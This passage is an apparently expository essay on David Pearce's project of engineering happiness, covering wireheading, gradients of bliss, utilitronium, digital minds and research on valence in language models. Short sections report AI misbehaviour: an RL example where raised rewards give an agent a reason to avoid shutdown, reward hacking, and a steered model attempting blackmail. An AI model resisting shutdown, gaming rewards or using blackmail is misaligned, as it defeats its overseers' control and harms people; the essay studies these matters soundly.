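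Gómez-Emilsson's solution is to rewire the brain so that each euphoria temporarily becomes less appealing and makes another easier to reach. His two imaginary wireheads, Leona and Link, work with intense zest in the morning, explore strange and creative states in the afternoon and relax completely at night, never falling below hedonic zero. Unlike Pearce's gradients, this cycle depends more on the time of day than on events, so it would not by itself alert Leona to a mistake at work. Gómez-Emilsson separately requires that she keep an accurate picture of her surroundings. A three-part day would also become repetitive by Bramble's standard, though Gómez-Emilsson wants his wireheads to keep exploring new states.

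The evidence for the cycle is indirect. Gómez-Emilsson analysed mood reports from hundreds of thousands of users of a social network, who chose from 176 words to describe their emotions. People who felt "blessed", "blissful" or "loved" tended to stay in positive moods unusually long. The analysis covers how moods follow one another now and does not test whether engineers could make them cycle.

Pearce takes stagnation more seriously than boredom. The sixth objection in *Superhappiness* is that a civilisation might settle into a state that is better than ours but far from the best possible, and never leave it. Pearce grants that he cannot exclude this. A world of meditative serenity might well stagnate, so he suggests favouring forms of happiness that depend more on dopamine and encourage curiosity and exploration, though he warns that these have pitfalls too. In chapter 4, he adds that even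 a badly sub-optimal paradise would be far preferable to the present, and that its inhabitants would presumably not consider it sub-optimal.

That last remark makes the problem worse, because people with no complaint have little reason to look for something better. Gradients alone do not solve it. People who always follow their pleasure could get stuck, like a climber who only walks uphill and stops at the top of the nearest hill even when there is a higher one nearby. Pearce proposes that psychedelic drugs might get them out, by analogy with simulated annealing, a technique that helps a computer's search escape a poor solution. He admits that the process may be violent or dangerous. Wireheads would have even less chance of escape, since no change they tried would feel any better.

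Chapter 4 also gives a moral reason not to let everyone become a wirehead. Other planets may have creatures that suffer as animals on Earth do, and Pearce thinks our descendants should look for them and help. Such a rescue would take advanced technology, wide research and a very long time, and people absorbed in their own ecstasy would never attempt it. This objection is stronger than most because it follows from his negative utilitarianism. But it applies only if such creatures exist, and even then a small number of people could stay off the machines to carry out the rescue.

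### Character, grief and meaning

In *The Other Side of Happiness* (2018), the psychologist Brock Bastian attacks Pearce by name, arguing first that people get used to any pleasure, as they do to the heat of a Jacuzzi. This is the hedonic treadmill again, and it shows only how hard Pearce's task is. Bastian also argues that pleasure depends on contrast, since a hot spa feels better after a freezing pool than after a lukewarm bath. But the spa still feels good after the lukewarm bath, which is not unpleasant, so the example shows that discomfort sharpens pleasure, not that pleasure requires it.

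His evidence about memory is more telling. Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman showed volunteers short films, some pleasant, such as ocean waves, and some unpleasant, such as corpses, and asked them to rate their feelings from moment to moment. Their later verdict on each film depended mainly on its most intense moment and its end, and hardly at all on its length. A life of gradients would have peaks to remember, unlike a life of uniform bliss, though Bastian would add that surviving the worst moments also teaches people what they can endure.

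Bastian's third argument rests on an experiment at Ohio State University. Across two studies, 167 students took either 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol or a placebo, and an hour later rated forty pictures from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive). The paracetamol group gave less extreme ratings to both the pleasant and the unpleasant pictures. In one of the studies, students also judged how much blue each picture contained, and the drug did not affect those judgments. Bastian infers that reducing pain is just as likely to reduce pleasure. But the drug narrowed the range of feeling, whereas Pearce wants to shift the whole range upwards. The experiment is a reason to be wary of crude methods, but at least one person, Jo Cameron, feels little pain and is still cheerful.

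Finally, Bastian cites the paradox of hedonism, the idea that people who aim directly at happiness tend to miss it. Checking their progress disappoints them, and the disappointment makes them less happy. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, concludes that this is a practical problem that depends on circumstances and does not undermine hedonism as a theory. The paradox hardly affects a person born with a high set-point, who does not need to pursue happiness.

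These arguments don't settle whether blissful people would be good people. In *Superhappiness*, Pearce accepts that drug-induced highs can make people selfish and reckless, but he thinks better engineering could do the opposite. Giving a tenth of one's income to Oxfam is less rewarding than spending it, so he would change the brain to make generosity, or sixteen hours of study, feel blissful. He answers those who fear the loss of heroism by recalling a joke that Madame de Staël would throw her friends into the water for the pleasure of fishing them out. Both replies defend only gradients, because a wirehead feels the same whether generous or mean, and bliss could not encourage either. Whoever decides which conduct to reward would also have great power over other people's characters, which Pearce does not address here.

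In Chapter 4, Pearce also responds to the idea that suffering brings personal growth. A person who lost their legs may say that the accident made them an artist, but Pearce argues that nobody would choose twenty years of suffering in advance for the sake of boundless self-development. He is probably right, but people often choose smaller amounts of suffering for similar reasons. People who train for marathons, for example, accept some misery because they expect it to improve them.

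Grief is the hardest case. In *Superhappiness*, Pearce writes that if he fell under a bus, he would want the accident to diminish his friends' well-being, since otherwise he would find it hard to think of them as friends. But he would not want them to suffer on his account. Uniform bliss fails this standard, because a wirehead's well-being would not change at all. In Chapter 4, Pearce considers an injured friend who is less happy than before but cannot suffer. He says love would show itself in an enormous effort to restore her to full happiness, but such an effort is of no use when the friend is dead.

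His answer about the bus addresses what the dead friend may reasonably ask for, but the mourner may want something else. On the scale of the earlier example, a mourner might fall from 20 to 10 and still feel better than people now feel at a good dinner. Many would find that an inadequate response to losing someone they love. Pearce can allow mourners to keep their grief, since he advocates abolishing only involuntary suffering, though he predicts that eventually nobody will want to keep it.

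Renstrom (2018), in *It's the End of the World as We Know It*, extends the worry to meaning. She argues that sadness makes happiness more powerful, and asks whether happiness would still be happiness if it were everyone's default. She quotes John the Savage, the outsider in *Brave New World*, who claims "the right to be unhappy". Pearce would let adults keep that right, but asks how far opponents may go in forcing others to suffer. His answer works less well for children, whose parents would choose their set-points. But children do not choose their genes now either, and some inherit a disposition to depression.

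### A docile society

Citizens in Huxley's novel take soma, a drug that keeps them content and obedient. Critics fear that rulers could use engineered happiness in the same way. In chapter 4, Pearce replies that the link between happiness and docility comes more from Huxley than from research. He reports that serotonin-boosting drugs raise an animal's rank in its group and may lead it to reject a subordinate role. He interprets depression as a form of submission, which once protected low-ranking animals from fights they would lose. On this view, happier people would be harder to exploit. He admits that his stories linking one brain chemical to one kind of behaviour are "travesties of the truth".

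Renstrom draws the opposite lesson from a similar theory. She cites the psychiatrists Anthony Stevens and John Price, who hold that depression evolved to make people accept a loss of status, and she emphasises that this reduces aggression. If the theory is correct, both she and Pearce have a point, because removing low mood would weaken the hold of the powerful and also remove one thing that keeps rivals from fighting.

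Pearce himself raises the danger, in the seventh objection of *Superhappiness*, that without low mood everyone might try to dominate everyone else and society could become ungovernable. He concedes that uncontrolled mass mood elevation might provoke "hypercompetitive behaviour" and increase the risk of global catastrophe. He writes that competition for dominance among men armed with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons is perhaps the gravest threat to life on Earth. He proposes strengthening empathy along with mood, for example with safe, long-acting drugs similar to MDMA. He also notes that nobody has systematically modelled how raised mood would affect social hierarchies.

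Pearce answers the fear of docility by saying that happy people are assertive, and the fear of conflict by making them more trusting. Each remedy brings back some of the other danger, since trusting people are easier to deceive. A workable balance may exist, but he gives no evidence of where it lies. Rulers who controlled a drug or the power supply to an electrode could threaten to cut it off, but they could not easily take away inherited happiness. Pearce's reply to Huxley is therefore more convincing for inherited gradients than for soma or electrodes. Inherited uniform bliss would be just as safe from such threats, but people who felt the same under any government would have no motive to resist a bad one.

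## Utilitronium and digital minds: the dispute up to 2026

A wirehead is still a person with a body that needs food. In classical utilitarianism, the goal is the greatest possible surplus of pleasure over pain, and neither the person nor the body is worth keeping for its own sake. A human brain does many things besides feel pleasure, so the same matter could presumably hold far more pleasure if engineers arranged it only for that purpose. Matter arranged this way is called utilitronium, and the argument for making it applies to all reachable matter.

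### The shockwave

In his essay on utilitronium, Pearce describes how self-replicating probes might spread it at nearly the speed of light, converting matter throughout our galaxy and then its supercluster, until the accelerating expansion of the universe put the remaining matter out of reach. The technology may be millennia away, but a classical utilitarian shouldn't value pleasure less because it comes later. The probes would convert people and animals too. Pearce (2012) concludes in *The Biointelligence Explosion* that, by the classical utilitarian standard, the most valuable outcome entails the extinction of intelligent life.

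Pearce warns against confusing a utilitronium shockwave with wireheading. A wirehead has no wish to convert anyone else, whereas an advanced civilisation would have to plan and launch a shockwave. His argument that selection works against uniform bliss therefore does not apply to a shockwave, since the probes spreading it would reproduce without needing to feel anything. Classical utilitarians would still have to decide what to build. Pearce asks whether a few "Jupiter minds" with sublime experiences would be better than the largest possible number of tiny flickers of bliss, and leaves the question open.

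Pearce thinks negative utilitarianism may be safer than classical utilitarianism, although philosophers usually consider it more dangerous because it seems to favour destroying the world. He argues that once suffering has ended, a negative utilitarian has no duties left, so nothing obliges a superintelligence to destroy a happy civilisation to create more bliss. In the May 2025 interview, he adds that his ethics favours paradise engineering, because it aims to remove even the faintest regret that life isn't everything one had hoped for.

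In the same interview, however, he accepts the label "lexical" negative utilitarian, meaning that happiness breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering. A happy civilisation and a universe of utilitronium both contain no suffering, so the tie-breaker favours utilitronium. Pearce can answer that ranking an outcome higher does not create a duty to bring it about. He could not answer that the conversion would distress the inhabitants, since people who never fall below hedonic zero cannot be distressed. Utilitronium might also be safer, because a living civilisation could slip back into suffering, though Pearce relies on multiple genetic safeguards to prevent that.

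### An island of gradients

Pearce thinks utilitronium appeals to almost no one partly because people expect to lose themselves in it. Someone who wakes up with a higher set-point keeps most of their memories, values and preferences, but undifferentiated bliss in the matter that used to be their body would not seem to be the same person. He does not consider this objection decisive. He doubts that an enduring self is a coherent idea, and he observes that people rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long and costs them their sense of identity, though they also expect to regain it afterwards and remember the experience.

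Pearce's compromise is to convert the whole universe into utilitronium except our own biosphere, or whatever civilisation succeeds it, where minds would live on gradients of bliss. He expects most objectors to accept this, because people today would not care if someone converted a rock on the far side of the moon. The exempt region would be so small that a classical utilitarian would give up only a negligible share of the possible pleasure.

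The bargain might not last, because a strict classical utilitarian would have no reason to spare the islanders once it became easy to convert them too. The islanders could also never expand. Any creatures on other planets would need an exemption as well, or the shockwave would end their suffering by killing them.

The compromise also raises the question of whether Pearce thinks gradients are better than uniform bliss or only more useful. Most of his reasons are about usefulness. He says that utilitronium "cannot motivate" anyone except a rare kind of systematiser, and that uniform bliss is incompatible with intelligence. In the 2012 essay, he grants that gradients of misery would support intelligence just as well as gradients of bliss. On his account, then, gradients of bliss are good because of their level of happiness, which is presumably higher in utilitronium. He does write that only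 gradients of bliss are consistent with "a rich subjective quality of intelligent life", but this does not show that intelligent life is better than mindless ecstasy. If unfeeling machines did all the planning and noticing, his case for the usefulness of gradients would largely disappear.

### Pleasure without a life

*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, an essay on the EA Forum, raises an objection about value that Pearce does not. It argues that technology could produce pleasure without the enormous numbers of happy lives that people tend to picture when they want to fill the universe with it. At present the two go together because only living things feel pleasure. The pleasure that takes the least computation to simulate might be a single moment on a loop, such as a man hearing his girlfriend accept his proposal, without the relationship that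 led up to it. Simulating people together might also take too much computation, because each person would have to represent all the others. Many isolated Robinson Crusoes could yield more pleasure for the same computing power.

The essay's extreme case is a universe that repeats one butterfly's delight as it sips nectar from a marigold. A utilitarian might reply that this could never happen, because pleasure may require consciousness, and consciousness may require something like a life. The essay argues by analogy that someone who would stop pursuing GDP if it ceased to track welfare does not fundamentally care about GDP. Similarly, anyone who would reject the butterfly universe if it were possible already values something besides pleasure. The argument works against people who would reject that universe, but not against a utilitarian who would accept it.

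Gradients alone would not satisfy this critic. The looped proposal has a gradient, from suspense to joy, but the man doesn't remember or learn anything. Pearce's gradients belong to continuing minds that use them to guide their lives. That is much closer to what the critic wants, although Pearce defends gradients mainly on other grounds.

### The binding argument

Most people who imagine simulated lives expect them to run on digital computers. Pearce denies that such computers could feel anything. His reasons are simpler than his usual way of stating them, as Magnus Vinding remarks at the start of *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience* (2021), an interview with Pearce. In the May 2025 interview, he argues as follows.

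1. Suppose, generously to the machines, that everything physical consists of experience at bottom, so that even a bit in a computer is a speck of experience.
2. Separate specks do not make a mind. That takes phenomenal binding, which joins colours, shapes and sounds into one experienced scene.
3. Classical physics cannot explain how some 86 billion separate neurons achieve this. A quantum superposition, which combines several possibilities, is a single state, so binding in the brain must consist of superpositions.
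4. A digital computer works only because its bits stay separate. Running a program rearranges the specks without joining them, however fast or complex the program is.
5. A digital computer therefore has no mind, and without a mind it has no pleasure or pain.

Pearce applies this conclusion to language models and even to a complete emulation of a human brain. He does not rule out minds in ultra-cold quantum computers, but he doubts that they would feel pleasure or pain, which he thinks depend on carbon and liquid water.

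The claim about neurons is the most vulnerable. In *David Pearce on the "Schrodinger's Neurons Conjecture"*, Pearce (2016) acknowledges that almost no scientifically informed person takes it seriously. He attributes this to decoherence, in which contact with the surroundings destroys a superposition. Perception seems to bind its objects over milliseconds, but superpositions in a warm brain should vanish far sooner.

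Pearce proposes to settle the question with molecular matter-wave interferometry, which detects the interference patterns produced by matter in superposition. If he is right, the patterns in the nervous system will match the structure of experience perfectly. A clear mismatch would be strong evidence against his view. A match would be astonishing, but it would not prove that binding requires superpositions, since computers might achieve it another way.

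Pearce admits that he could be mistaken. He said in 2025 that if classical computers can support unified minds that feel pleasure and pain, the abolitionist project as he conceives it "would be transformed". He does not say how, but the project would at least have to cover minds that anyone with the hardware could copy and edit, and gene therapy would not help them.

### Uploading and the functionalist reply

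Pearce had already discussed such minds under the tenth objection in BLTC's *Superhappiness*. The objection is that we needn't bother with biology because we could scan our brains, run them as software and reprogram them to be happy, perhaps within decades. The objection relies on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. Pearce compares this view to chess, where a game is the same whether the pieces are wooden or on a screen. He thinks the comparison fails because the feel of the pieces is irrelevant to chess, whereas what it feels like to be someone is essential to who they are.

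Uploading could therefore produce zombies, which behave like us but feel nothing. Pearce calls this perhaps the biggest existential risk humanity has ever contemplated, but he also remarks that uploading would almost certainly abolish suffering "one way or the other", since zombies don't suffer. A strict negative utilitarian would not object to that result, but a classical utilitarian who built utilitronium from computers would, in that case, have destroyed everything of value and gained nothing.

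A functionalist can reply to the binding argument that unified experience does not require joining separate specks of experience. A program can play chess even though none of the transistors it runs on can. On this view, an experience is unified when information about its parts jointly guides one system's memory, speech and action. Neurons also appear to work classically, so our own unified experience is some evidence that classical parts are enough. This reply does not explain why any such organisation should feel like something.

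Pearce's position also has an internal difficulty. He argues that consciousness must have effects, since otherwise we could not talk about it. But he grants that an impossibly large Turing machine, an idealised digital computer, could reproduce a person's behaviour without feeling anything. That behaviour would include talking about consciousness, so such talk doesn't require consciousness. For the same reason, machines' reports of their own feelings are weak evidence that they have any.

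### How good could a digital life be?

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) assume that suitably designed AI could be conscious, and ask how much such minds could benefit from resources. They distinguish two ways a digital mind might be happier than a human. It could spend more of its time in pleasant states, because its designers could remove the boredom and tolerance that cut human pleasures short. It could also feel pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce.

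Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason to think that human pleasure falls short of what is possible. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, but no single meal or mating adds nearly as many. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, and engineers could build minds whose pleasures were as intense as the worst torments. Shulman and Bostrom cite Pearce's gradients as a way to improve human lives, but expect the change to be easier in new digital minds, which need no brain surgery and have no existing identity to preserve.

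Most of what they describe is compatible with either gradients or uniform bliss. A mind that never tires of its pleasures could still enjoy some more than others. If Pearce is right about binding, neither kind of digital happiness is possible, and their argument would apply only to other kinds of minds.

### Adding a constant to the reward

Raising every reward is trivial in an artificial agent trained by reinforcement learning, which receives a number after each action and learns to collect as much as it can. Such an agent usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of its situation is then

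V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If a programmer adds c to every reward in a task that never ends, every value rises by c + γc + γ²c + …, which equals c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With c = 20 and γ = 0.9, every course of action gains 200, so the best one stays the best. This is analogous to raising a person's hedonic set-point without changing their preferences.

The result can fail when the agent is able to end the task. Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1, the discount factor is 0.9, and leaving is worth 0. Staying forever is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, so the agent leaves. Adding 2 to each reward makes each step worth +1 and staying forever worth +10, so the agent stays. A designer who raised an agent's rewards out of kindness might give it a reason to avoid being switched off.

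Reward does not obviously correspond to happiness. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, equate reward with pleasure and define happiness as the amount by which things turn out better than the agent expected. They calculate this as the reward, plus the discount factor γ times the estimated value of the new situation, minus the estimated value of the old one. If an agent always receives a reward of 25 and has learned to expect it, then with γ = 0.9 the estimated value of its situation is always 25/(1 − 0.9) = 250, and its happiness is 25 + 0.9 × 250 − 250 = 0.

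By this measure, fully predictable uniform bliss produces no happiness, and gradients of bliss average zero too. Suppose the reward is 14 or 25 with equal probability, as in the earlier example of a visit that ends in a quarrel or a good dinner. The average is 19.5, so the situation is worth 195. A reward of 25 gives a happiness of +5.5, and a reward of 14 gives −5.5. Daswani and Leike prove that, in general, an agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero. Adding a constant to every reward can't raise its happiness permanently, so the definition models the hedonic treadmill. Daswani and Leike concede that it doesn't explain why people have different set-points.

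Pearce would probably identify hedonic tone with their "pleasure", which stays at 25. Daswani and Leike reject reward as a measure of happiness because adding a constant to it changes it greatly but leaves the agent's problem essentially the same. They tested their own definition against a smartphone experiment in which people gambled for rewards and rated their happiness. The definition correlated with the ratings at 0.56 on average, slightly less than the sum of the rewards did at 0.59, so they call the analysis inconclusive. They set consciousness aside completely, and these calculations don't show that an agent feels its reward.

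### Reward hacking, and an essay Pearce did not write

Artificial agents sometimes increase their reward without doing what their designers wanted, which is called reward hacking. Critics can compare paradise engineering to this and argue that raising the hedonic set-point improves the score without achieving the real goal, a flourishing life.

HedWeb has a reply in a 2026 edition of the wireheading essay. The edition bears Pearce's name, but he did not write it. A record on the same site shows that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, produced it when asked for an update. The reply is that living things have no outside designer whose goal their pleasure could misrepresent, so raising the set-point changes their own evaluation rather than exploiting a stand-in for it. This overlooks that people also desire things other than pleasure, and pleasure can still fail to track those desires.

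Another record shows that Claude also wrote a 2026 successor to *Superhappiness*. The authorship of *The Hedonistic Imperative (2026)* is less clear. The text refers to Pearce in the third person and proposes testing his theory of binding with magnetometry, whereas he proposes interferometry. It is not a safe source for his opinions.

### Measuring valence in language models

Researchers have recently begun to look directly for valence in language models. Most look for "functional" valence, meaning internal states that affect behaviour as pleasure and pain do, whether or not anything feels them. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews three prominent attempts.

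Ren and colleagues showed 56 models pairs of conversations, formatted as though the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier or less sad. The answers were consistent enough to assign each conversation a score, and larger models were more consistent. The researchers also estimated a zero point, so they could classify a conversation as good or bad, not just better or worse than another. This zero point is the closest these experiments come to hedonic zero. The scores correlated only moderately with the models' ratings of their own happiness (0.47 on average across 42 models). The models were also judging conversations that the researchers had pasted in, not ones they had taken part in.

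Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotions. The main dimension along which the patterns differed correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to attempt blackmail. But the model used the same patterns for its own character, for users and for people in stories, so they may represent the idea of an emotion without being an emotion. In the third study, Han and colleagues trained a small model to find its way through a maze of rewarding and punishing tiles, and extracted an internal "welfare" axis.

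Williams concludes that these methods do not adequately separate valence from preferences, value judgements or role-play. A model might prefer one conversation to another, or judge that a kind assistant would prefer it, without being in a pleasant or unpleasant state.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tried to avoid the problem by ignoring what models say about themselves. They had models write about two "zones" with meaningless names. They then had each model reprocess the same text while they added a positive or negative pattern to its internal activity for one zone only. Finally, they switched the pattern off and asked the model to choose a zone. The words were always identical, and only the stored traces of earlier computation differed. In five of the seven models, more positive patterns reliably made the model more likely to choose the zone paired with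 them.

In a further check, the effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit. This makes it harder to interpret the effect as the memory of a feeling, because the models seem to have learned that the zone was good or bad, not that they had felt good or bad in it.

Berg and Kaiser also gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, tools to adjust its own internal activity, which is a simple test for wireheading. The model did not tend to give itself the positive pattern, but it regularly removed the negative one, more often at higher doses and more often than it removed random patterns. An animal that did this would seem to be escaping something unpleasant without craving constant pleasure. In a language model, the behaviour could come from associations learned in training, and Berg and Kaiser leave open whether the model experiences anything.
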